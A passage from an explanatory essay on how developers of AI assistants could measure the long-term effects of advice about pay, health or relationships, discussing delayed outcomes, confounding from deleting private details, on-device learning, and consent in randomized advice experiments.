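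Delay matters because models change quickly. Meta developed 15 versions of its chatbot model in 15 months, so if a user got a raise six months after receiving advice, the advice would have come from a model about six versions old. Old data can also be less useful. When Meta trained the same model on conversations from either its latest version or earlier ones, the recent conversations led to 10.6% more use among active users. Expert ratings and other process measures are available sooner, but the developer still needs some later results to check that these measures predict what happens to people.

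To collect those results, a developer has to link private conversations to users' pay, health or marriages months later. Deleting sensitive details protects users, but it can bring confounding back. Suppose the assistant is more likely to say "ask now" to users who mention a rival job offer, and the developer then deletes those mentions. In the remaining records, users who were told "ask now" will be more likely to have had another offer. The developer can prevent this confounding by saving the probability of each kind of advice before deleting the details, then using it for inverse probability weighting.

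Kongsilp studied small models partly because they can learn on the user's own device, without sending conversations to a company. Learning on the device could work for tasks that people repeat every day, but it is much less promising for advice about pay, because a phone might record only one raise a year.

Liang and colleagues used simulated results partly because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice is ethically difficult. Chance already affects which answers users get, but a developer running an experiment may deliberately give some people advice that the assistant would rarely have given. This is much easier to justify when informed advisers disagree, for example about whether to name a figure first in a pay negotiation, than when the developer has good reason to think that one answer is worse. Consent is also harder to obtain for relationship advice, because the advice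 affects a partner who may not know about the experiment.

The developer should ask for consent before the assistant answers. If it asks afterwards, people who liked the answer may be more willing to take part, which will bias the results in the same way as when only some users report back. People who agree in advance may still differ from those who refuse, so the best advice for them may not be the best for everyone. But the comparison between the answers will be fair, because each participant's answer will have been chosen at random.
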